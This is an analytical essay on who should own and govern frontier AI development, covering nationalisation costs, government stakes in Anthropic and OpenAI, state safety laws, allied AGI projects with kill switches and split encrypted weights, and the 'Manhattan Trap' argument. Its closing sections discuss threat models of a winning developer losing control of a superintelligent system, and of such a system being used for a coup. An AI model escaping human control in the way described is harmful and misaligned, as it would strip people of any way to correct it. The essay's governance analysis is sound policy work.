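Public ownership could have removed the commercial reason for dropping the pledge, provided that the public laboratory wasn't racing anyone. It would have done less to prevent the break-in, since government employees running the same test could have made the same mistake. If the state project were secret, the public might never have heard about it. People who prefer to regulate private developers can also use both events as evidence.

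### Buying, seizing or rescuing a company

The simplest way for a government to own a company is to buy its shares. Anthropic's shares closed at a record $126 on 4 December, valuing the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026). OpenAI is not listed, but investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources quoted by Bloomberg.

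Buying Anthropic would actually cost more. On the company's first day of trading, Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) valued it at $1.75 trillion when a share cost $97.17. That implies about 18 billion shares, while the December figure implies about 13 billion. The larger count probably includes employees' stock options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, and a buyer of the whole company would have to pay for those too. Buyers of listed companies usually also offer a premium over the market price, often around 30 percent, to persuade shareholders to sell.

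| Cost of a purchase, in trillions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reported value | 1.66 | 1.25 | 2.91 |
| Counting all 18 billion Anthropic shares at $126 | 2.27 | 1.25 | 3.52 |
| The same with a 30 percent premium | 2.95 | 1.63 | 4.58 |

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. If it borrowed $4.58 trillion at 4 percent for the purchase, the interest alone would be $183 billion a year, nearly as much as the research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders mention. The purchase would still not create a centralised project, because Google, Meta and xAI would continue to build frontier models.

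The buyer would also take over the companies' obligations. Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute, and expects to spend $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on about $10 billion of revenue, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

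Buying a company at market value also makes little sense if the aim is the kind of laboratory Schneier and Sanders want, because the share price reflects the profits investors expect. A government that then turned away advertisers, opened up the models and limited training would have paid for profits it did not intend to make.

Congress could instead pass a law to take the companies against their owners' will. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and courts usually measure this by market value. The government would avoid paying the premium, but it would still owe something like $3 trillion.

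A president who tried to take over AI companies without Congress would face the precedent set by the steel seizure case of 1952. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so, since neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave it to him. Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it. The ruling leaves Congress free to authorise a seizure.

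Ackerman looks to the Defense Production Act for a way round the ruling. Title II of the original Act let the president requisition materials and property, but Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953. Forever Wars suggests quietly restoring it when the Act next comes up for renewal. Otherwise, the government could declare AI a scarce and critical resource, wait until the companies needed rescuing, and set contract prices just short of confiscation. If judges objected, Ackerman would consider adding justices to the Supreme Court. But the old Title II required the government to pay just compensation, so restoring it would not allow the seizure without payment that he wants.

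The current reach of the Defense Production Act is also uncertain. In February, the Pentagon threatened to use it to get Anthropic's technology on its own terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that whether the Act allowed this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities helped both sides. The Act is a weak basis for taking a whole company if lawyers can't say whether it lets the Pentagon dictate the terms of one contract.

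Rescuing a failed company would be much cheaper, because lenders are repaid before shareholders and the shares may be worth almost nothing. The government could lend money in return for ownership, as it did with General Motors, or buy the model weights and equipment through a bankruptcy court. American bankruptcy law also lets a failed company drop many long-term contracts, so a new owner might avoid much of the $900 billion. The suppliers who had counted on that money, some of whom are building data centres with it, would bear the loss.

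Schneier and Sanders are therefore sensible to wait for a failure, but there hadn't been one by early December. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest share offering ever. Its share price then swung between $73.85 and $115.10 in seven trading sessions, so investors are far from sure what it is worth. OpenAI looks more vulnerable. It postponed its listing and raised about half the $30 billion it had wanted, and its sales were running almost 20 percent below its internal target in late November. But investors had not rejected it, since it could still raise billions at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

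### Minority stakes

Governments have shown more interest in owning a small part of AI companies. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported early talks about giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, values the stake at $42.6 billion, using OpenAI's March valuation. At November's valuation it would be worth $62.5 billion. OpenAI suggested that other leading AI companies do the same and that the shares go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. The deal might need an act of Congress. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that White House officials disagreed about where the shares should go. The treasury secretary wanted to put them in savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is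 a state-owned investment fund.

The precedent is Intel, in which the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the chipmaker. By July 2026 the stake was worth $67 billion, if Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* is right. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, it has a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions.

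India's government pays for computing power to help domestic companies train models, and Kalash cites reports that it could receive a small share of one of those companies, Sarvam AI, in return. This is easier to defend than the OpenAI proposal because the public would be getting something for money it had put in at an early and risky stage.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Sanders of the Guardian article) would tax the largest AI companies once, at 50 percent of their stock, which is ten times what OpenAI offered. It would cover any company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders expects the fund to hold nearly $7 trillion and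 to pay every American more than $1,000 a year through a 5 percent dividend. The companies would need a combined value of about $14 trillion for half their stock to be worth that much, so he must be counting far more than OpenAI and Anthropic.

TAG24 reports that the bill has virtually no chance in Congress. If it passed, the companies would surely argue in court that a tax of half a company, payable in voting shares, was a seizure without compensation.

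### A public model in Switzerland

Schneier and Sanders point out that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. The Swiss example shows what a public laboratory can do on a small budget. In September 2025 the country's two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion word fragments from more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 percent of the material was not in English.

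Apertus is more open than most open-weight models, whose developers publish the finished weights but keep the training data and methods private. The Swiss team also published the training code, the methods for assembling the data and intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders can check how the model was made. The team excluded from the training data websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when the request came after the pages had been copied. These practices are close to the standards that Schneier and Sanders want for a public American laboratory.

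The wider programme behind Apertus has a grant of about 20 million Swiss francs for four years, plus time on a public supercomputer. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, the equivalent of the Swiss grant about every six hours. This comparison excludes the cost of the supercomputer, but including it would not come close to closing the gap.

The difference in resources affects what the model can do. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each word fragment, so the larger Apertus needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier, took about three times as many. On the Swiss team's own average of general language tests, Apertus scored 67.5 percent, level with a 70-billion-weight model that Meta had released in July 2024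 (67.3) and behind a Chinese model of similar size (69.8). Neither was the best model of its time, so Apertus was well over a year behind the best models when it came out, and those have improved a lot since.

Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build a useful model and let everyone examine it. It provides little evidence about whether a public body could run a frontier laboratory, because nobody gave the Swiss team the money to try. An equally open frontier laboratory would help China catch up, which Schneier and Sanders can accept because they don't want the public laboratory to race.

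### Owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to go easy on it. Kalash warns that the government may become less willing to investigate the company, hold it liable for harm or challenge it over unfair competition. Suppose the US government held 5 percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic, stakes together worth about $146 billion at the latest valuations. Officials writing a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would know that it would cost the government nearly $15 billion.

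The US government already buys from these companies and reviews their models. When OpenAI proposed the 5 percent stake, the White House had just asked the company to limit the release of its next model. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), sees the stake as a cut Trump was demanding in return for leaving the companies alone, and asks who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. Kalash expects some companies to welcome a small public stake as political insurance, because it could cost them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up.

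Kalash proposes a ring-fenced fund, legally separate from the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them. The fund's voting rights would be limited or suspended, and it would either have no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a purely financial task. It could not tell a company what its models may output. Government contracts would stay open to competitors, and the competition authorities would keep all their powers. Kalash would also rule out any automatic rescue of a failing company and have the state negotiate protections in advance, such as access to safety documents if the company went under.

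These rules would make it harder for officials to use shares as a weapon or a bribe, but some of the conflict would remain. If the fund paid every voter a dividend, any politician who proposed a costly safety rule would also be proposing to cut that dividend. The rules would also remove most of what Schneier, Nathan Sanders and Ackerman want from ownership. A fund that can't vote can't stop a company from dropping a safety pledge. The public would receive part of the profits, but the same executives would still make the decisions. Bernie Sanders's commission could intervene, but its members would also manage the fund that pays the dividend.

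Ring-fencing does not work if the state owns the whole laboratory, because someone in government has to run it. The nearest equivalent is a separate regulator. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a new agency. A national AI laboratory would need a similar split, and its regulator would sometimes have to stop the president's own project. Whether a regulator inside the government could do that depends on how far courts, legislators and the public could check a state monopoly.

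## The case for several private developers

A regulator can stop a private company more easily than it can stop the president's own project. That is one reason to leave frontier AI to competing firms, make them obey the law, and have the state act as their customer and supporter. Advocates of this arrangement disagree about how much law it needs. Some would be content with taxes and rules that apply to every business, while others want a regulator that can halt a training run.

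### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world buy shares in them. He thinks the AI industry already roughly fits this description, so his proposal is partly an argument against changing it, and especially against nationalising it.

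In his example, every share earns part of the profits, but voting power depends on the class of share. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, which would have one vote each. Class B shares would have ten votes and Class C shares a thousand, and a company might sell both only to citizens of countries that had agreed to common rules for responsible AI. Founders could also have Class C shares. He would encourage even rival powers to invest, up to a limit such as 20 percent for any one country.

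The host government, which Bostrom assumes is American, would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. That would rule out Bernie Sanders's tax of half the company's stock. The government could still ban a dangerous product, vet the staff, or stop development until the company met safety standards. In case the government broke its promises, Bostrom suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, and even giving foreign governments cryptographic keys. American data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending signed messages, so two-thirds of them, say, could shut the data centres down by stopping their messages.

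A president seems unlikely to agree to the keys. The promises are also weaker than they look, because Congress can repeal a law, and a government with the legal power to halt development can destroy a company's value without seizing the company.

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, the government could subsidise a chosen firm, let it buy its competitors, and refuse everyone else a licence. The firm could then pause for safety work without losing its place. If officials also directed its research, this would be a centralised national AI project with private shareholders. Only the version with several companies, which is close to today's industry, belongs to the case for several developers. Competition would probably bring faster progress and lower prices, but no company could pause for long without falling behind.

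Bostrom argues that either version would spread ownership more fairly than a national project. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 percent even if every American had an equal stake. He compares the arrangements by Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If 4.2 percent of people own equal parts and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread the money further.

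The gap is small, and one of the two figures is a rough estimate. It also looks different within the United States, where the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of listed shares. An American with no savings would have an equal stake in a fairly run state project but none in a share offering.

Bostrom argues for private development on grounds of stability. Courts have long enforced property rights and company law, whereas a new agency for superintelligence would have to invent its checks during an emergency. A private company and a government can also block each other. Influential people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would feel slightly less need to race, though he expects rival states to keep their own projects.

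### What a shareholder can decide

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 partly tested Bostrom's plan, because anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of a frontier developer. The company has five classes of common stock but offered the public only one, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the powers of each class.

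| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of general votes between them |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of general votes, from one share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
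| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No general votes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, whose job is to hold the company to its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule it. Any four of the seven founders can cast 50.1 percent of the votes. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that buyers of Class A shares cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

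This means Bostrom's comparison does not hold for influence. If people around the world owned Class A shares as unequally as he estimates and seven founders had 50.1 percent of the votes, the Gini coefficient for votes would be between 0.95 and 0.96, about the same as for the American state project in his comparison.

A foreign government would do little better. With 20 percent of the Class A shares it would have about 10 percent of general votes, and a fifth of the company would cost some $330 billion at December's price. The United States might not allow the purchase anyway. According to Bostrom, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a federal body, can block foreigners from buying a controlling interest and sometimes a large minority stake. Security rules for defence contractors can also restrict a foreign investor's votes and access to information. In November, leaders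 of both parties in the House wanted to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same politicians would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese state fund as part-owner of Anthropic.

Many ordinary savers own shares only through funds, and the fund manager usually votes those shares. Three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom likens this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their power. Unlike voters, who can dismiss a representative, savers can only move their money to another fund.

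A listed company gives its shareholders part of the profits, and it must also publish its accounts, risks and voting rules for anyone to read. Bostrom counts these disclosures among the reasons AI companies have preferred to stay private. He also lists several ways for foreign governments to influence a company that seem stronger than owning shares, such as banning a product at home or, as a last resort, seizing a data centre on their own territory.

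### Politics inside the laboratory

Adam Thierer opposes letting governments buy even minority stakes in AI developers, which Bostrom would allow. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he treats stakes and profit-sharing deals as a soft form of nationalisation.

Thierer sees markets as a process of discovery. Nobody could have predicted which firms would succeed in AI, and some of today's leaders were unknown a few years ago. If the state owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms and methods deserved support, and companies would put their effort into pleasing them. He gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to the board in the late 1970s, and Kahn concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the only solution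 was to abolish it.

This is a fair warning, but those airlines were private, so Kahn's experience counts at least as much against a licensing agency for AI companies as against a state laboratory. The argument about discovery was also more convincing when a few people could start an internet company cheaply. Few newcomers can afford to train a frontier model, whoever owns the existing laboratories.

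Thierer is more persuasive about speech. A government that owned the models people use to find information could influence their answers. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and that the Federal Communications Commission chairman has threatened broadcasters' licences over coverage he disliked. An official with similar power over an AI company could ask for more favourable answers about the president. American courts generally let the government choose what it says in its own name, so a state-owned model might have less legal protection from political instructions than a private one. With several developers, users can at least compare answers from different models.

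He would deal with the dangers of AI through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, also reject the presumption that a new technology needs new forms of government control. General rules, such as liability for harm, work well when the victims can sue and the company can pay. They offer much less protection against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

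### Contracts instead of seizure

A state can organise an industry for a national purpose without changing who owns it. The usual American precedent is the Second World War, which the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* applies to AI. Benson Pham wrote the essay as a politics student in a university chapter of the society, a foreign policy group. He argues that Franklin Roosevelt left Detroit's factories in private hands and put business executives in charge of the War Production Board, with Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears as its chairman. The government guaranteed to buy what companies made, and the companies ran production. The board oversaw the production of about $185 billion worth of arms and supplies.

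The wartime economy was less private than it sounds. Pham acknowledges that the government financed and owned many of the plants, which contractors operated. The board also had powers that no AI regulator has today, and in 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars. Roosevelt did seize some companies, mostly over labour disputes, and in 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a chain of shops, out of his office. The wartime economy would be as good a precedent for state-owned data centres with private operators as for the present AI industry.

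Wartime contracts also gave Washington more influence than AI contracts do. Bostrom says the government controls defence companies such as Lockheed Martin partly because it is their main customer. The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2025 were each worth at most about 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026.

Pham proposes a National AGI Consortium, which would support AI companies without trying to control them. It would speed up permits and connections to the electricity grid, share the national laboratories' computers, and pay for research that no single firm has enough reason to fund, such as work on standards for testing models. He bases the proposal partly on SEMATECH, a consortium that fourteen American chip companies and the Defense Department financed in equal parts from the late 1980s. Member companies would have a majority on the AI consortium's board and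 match the federal money. The consortium could not develop AGI products of its own, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

This would help with the electricity shortage, which companies can't solve alone. It would be almost useless as a check on the companies, since they would control the board, and Pham doesn't give it that role.

### A cautious verdict

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 Forethought research note updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their AGI development. They compare one project with several on racing, power concentration and information security. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", because of the danger of concentrated power. They do not start from a commitment to free markets.

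They hold this view tentatively, describing the overall effect as very unclear, and they warn against being very confident that centralising would be good. Their guess also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone with a much higher figure might accept more concentrated power in return for safer development. They also think the number of projects matters less than how well each is run, so they would rather improve both arrangements than campaign for either.

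The market may not keep several developers in business. Hadshar and Davidson expect fewer companies to survive as training gets more expensive, though not necessarily only one. A second company can cover its costs if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it. A more serious threat is that one company automates its own research and leaves the rest behind. To prevent this, a law could require the leader to offer others cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. These rules would keep competitors from falling too far behind, but they would also give spies more copies of powerful models to steal.

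Hadshar and Davidson think it is fairly feasible to regulate the harmful effects of racing between Western companies. They say they could be wrong about this, because good regulation is difficult in such a young field.

### What the law requires now

Private ownership therefore needs binding rules, especially since companies have shown how easily they can withdraw voluntary ones. Three American states have passed such rules for frontier AI. California's law is in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard because they are so alike and developers will offer the same models across the country.

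The Illinois law goes furthest. Developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and employees who raise concerns get confidential channels and legal protection, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement.

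These rules mainly require companies to make disclosures and let someone check them. A company that published a weak safety plan, followed it and reported its accidents could probably comply. Anthropic could probably still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as it published the change. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the penalties are small. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in an hour.

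The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government has spent the past year trying to limit state ones. In December 2025 an executive order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. Two months later the White House wrote to Utah's senate to oppose a Republican bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee unanimously but died in the Senate.

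The technology industry complains that fifty states could write fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, said at a debate on 1 December that companies need one national approach. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, the bill's Utah sponsor, objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

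The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is meant to settle this. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about sixteen times as many as the larger Apertus model needed. The July text would have barred states from imposing new rules on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the Illinois law. One of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can still veto what they pass.

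### Slowing competitors without merging them

Disclosure does little to stop a race, because a company can race openly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that the filing makes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, the core of the business plan, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position needs a rule that also binds its competitors before it will slow down.

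Suppose again that the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest domestic rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. The law requires any developer whose model shows a certain dangerous ability to stop training for three months. The leader reaches that point first and stops until the end of month three. Its rival reaches it at the end of month two and stops until the end of month five. When both are training again, they are still two months apart, so the leader has lost nothing to its rival by obeying. The Chinese laboratory, which the law doesn't bind, is now five months behind instead of eight. A merged project that paused for three months would have lost just as much of its lead over the Chinese laboratory.

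Some current proposals would move the law in this direction. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. They also say that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that risk a catastrophe. Amodei suggests a wait before a new model may help develop its successor, which would work much like the three-month rule.

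The rule fails if the rival can avoid triggering it. A company that tests its own models can test them less thoroughly, or keep a strong model for internal use and say little about it. The government would need inspectors with access during training, because a yearly audit is too slow when a model may be out of date within months. Penalties would also have to exceed what a company gains by being first.

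Bostrom doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with very rapid progress, because officials take time to draft and test a rule. He compares relying on written rules to managing a military campaign by issuing regulatory codes. He suggests regular meetings between an AI company and a government task force, officials working inside the company, or an oversight board that watches it continuously. These measures would probably make regulation faster, but they would also bring it closer to state control, since an official who can stop a training run within a day has a large say in what the company builds.

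## The case for a shared project, or for not racing

A national project and a group of regulated American companies would both leave frontier AI under American control. Some researchers want the US to share that control with other countries. Others think nobody should race to build superintelligence, however many governments take part.

### A partnership with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and Western AI companies. The intended allies are Britain, European NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, mainly because of espionage.

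Proposals like this are often called a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory that European countries built together because none of them could easily afford its machines alone. Belfield prefers to compare the project to the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds and allies help pay for. Allies that contribute more get more of the technology, a better chance at subcontracts and an earlier place in the queue. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

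Besides money, the allies would bring things that the United States cannot easily replace. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. In return, the allies would get access to the finished models, either over the internet or through licensed organisations in each country that held a copy of the weights. They could object and could always withdraw, but they probably wouldn't get a vote, because Belfield expects the US government to consult them and then decide.

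He thinks a fully state-run project is very unlikely. He points out that it would be expensive and face legal obstacles, and that the US government has had little interest in large nationalisations for decades. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a government that prevented them from profiting from AI could bring down the whole stock market. The Defense Production Act is also not much use for running a company. Since investors already want to pay for AI, he expects officials to add public money to theirs.

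The Dutch and Taiwanese factories are now a much better reason to include allies than the allies' money is. In 2024 he expected allies to be useful partly because a single cluster of chips might soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but Anthropic alone has since made spending commitments of that size without money from any allied government.

The partnership would start with one pilot data centre and one training run, and build a larger cluster every year or two if the previous one had gone well. It would absorb its competitors only after that. Belfield would not ban private training, but chip makers would sell their newest chips mainly, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, which would pass on its old ones. This would amount to a ban for any company that wanted to stay at the frontier. The partnership would then be a centralised project with foreign partners, and Belfield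 accepts that it would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to one.

He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy, safety and peacefulness. It is second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are one person's judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are.

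The allied project does well in this ranking largely because it needs other people's consent. A president who wanted to use AI for a surprise attack would have to persuade several governments and companies without the secret getting out. That is a real obstacle while the project still depends on further shipments of chips. But Belfield would put the data centres in the United States, under American guards. Once a very capable model was running there, an ally that withdrew would lose access, and the United States would still have the model.

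### Votes, kill switches and divided weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a more detailed design, meant to stop the United States from keeping the model for itself. The design is based on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The paper is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

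The project would have nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. Taiwan is left out because including it would make it harder for China to join later. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and outside governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

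The project would have a monopoly on frontier training, which its members would ban anywhere else. It would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and its training runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. A country outside the project that stopped its own frontier training would get cheap access to the models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and its share of the equity. A country that refused would lose all trade in AI and AI-made products. The aim is a lead big enough for the project to pause for a few months at a time when AI begins to improve itself quickly.

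Forethought relies on several measures to prevent a dictatorship. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone by simple majority. Major ones, such as which values to train into a model or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four of the other founders could block an American proposal by voting against it.

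The two-thirds vote is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the United States could reach two-thirds alone. Companies and individuals may buy equity but may not vote it. If they bought the whole 23 percent and their votes were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, and the founders' agreement would be the only real limit.

Votes would also mean little if American soldiers took over the data centres, so half of them would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. The note rightly makes this conditional on technical feasibility. Encryption easily protects stored weights, but chips have to work with decrypted weights while a model is running. Unless the hardware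 could keep those secret, a government that seized a working data centre might be able to copy them before anyone abroad used a kill switch.

Forethought's political argument seems stronger than its engineering argument. Each country would fear that the others would overpower it, so it would insist on checks. Leaders who want to be dictators are also fairly unusual in democracies, so nine governments are less likely to agree on a seizure of power than one government is to want it.

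### Why the leader would join

Forethought argues that the United States would give up little by sharing, even though a country that is ahead has an obvious reason to refuse. It would keep a voting majority on most questions and help to run a monopoly, while its partners shared the cost and guaranteed it the first supply of advanced chips. Talented people who distrusted a purely American project might agree to work for a shared one.

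Allies could also penalise the United States for refusing. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, or threaten to sell them to China. Other countries could close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Belfield doubts that this rival programme is credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American forces to defend them against China. Forethought replies that governments would take much bigger risks if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. And since the plan requires so little of the United States, the threats might not have to be very credible.

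The terms that might persuade the US to join a shared project would also leave it in charge. Each extra veto for the allies would make an American dictatorship harder, but it would also make the US less likely to join. The design's main safeguard is the vote on a short list of major decisions. An American majority could still choose the contractors and security staff, who might matter more than a vote if someone attempted a coup.

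American politics is a long way from any of this. In September, President Trump repeated to the UN General Assembly his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Forethought gives the best argument for working out the details anyway, which is that a frightening event could suddenly change what politicians are willing to consider.

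Even then, Chinese leaders might see a nine-country monopoly as the same race with more countries on the American side. China could join later, but the United States would still have most of the votes.

### The trap in the argument for racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, what Aschenbrenner and others believe about superintelligence, and argue that these beliefs are reasons not to race.

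The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Supporters of the race need both assumptions, because coming second would be tolerable if there were no decisive advantage, and governments wouldn't be racing if they didn't know about it.

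Suppose the Chinese government sees that an American project is close to success and expects to lose its nuclear deterrent for good. It might prefer to attack the data centres and chip factories first, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. The United States would be safe from this if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but such large data centres are very hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans had no time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can't copy the work has more reason to destroy it.

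The second danger is that the winner loses control of its own system. If AI improved gradually, rivals would keep up or step in, so only a very sudden jump in ability could leave them helpless. Such a jump would also give researchers the least time to find out whether methods that controlled one model still worked on the next. Losing control would do the most harm if the system could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that loss of control is more likely, and more harmful, in the world that supporters of the race describe, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

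The last danger is to democracy in the winning country. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat the American one, so a company, a project leader or a few security officials who controlled it could stage a coup. A race makes this worse because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the public little chance to build in checks.

### If only some of the assumptions hold

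This is a strong reply to someone who firmly accepts all the assumptions. Many politicians do not, so it matters how much of the argument still holds without one of those assumptions.

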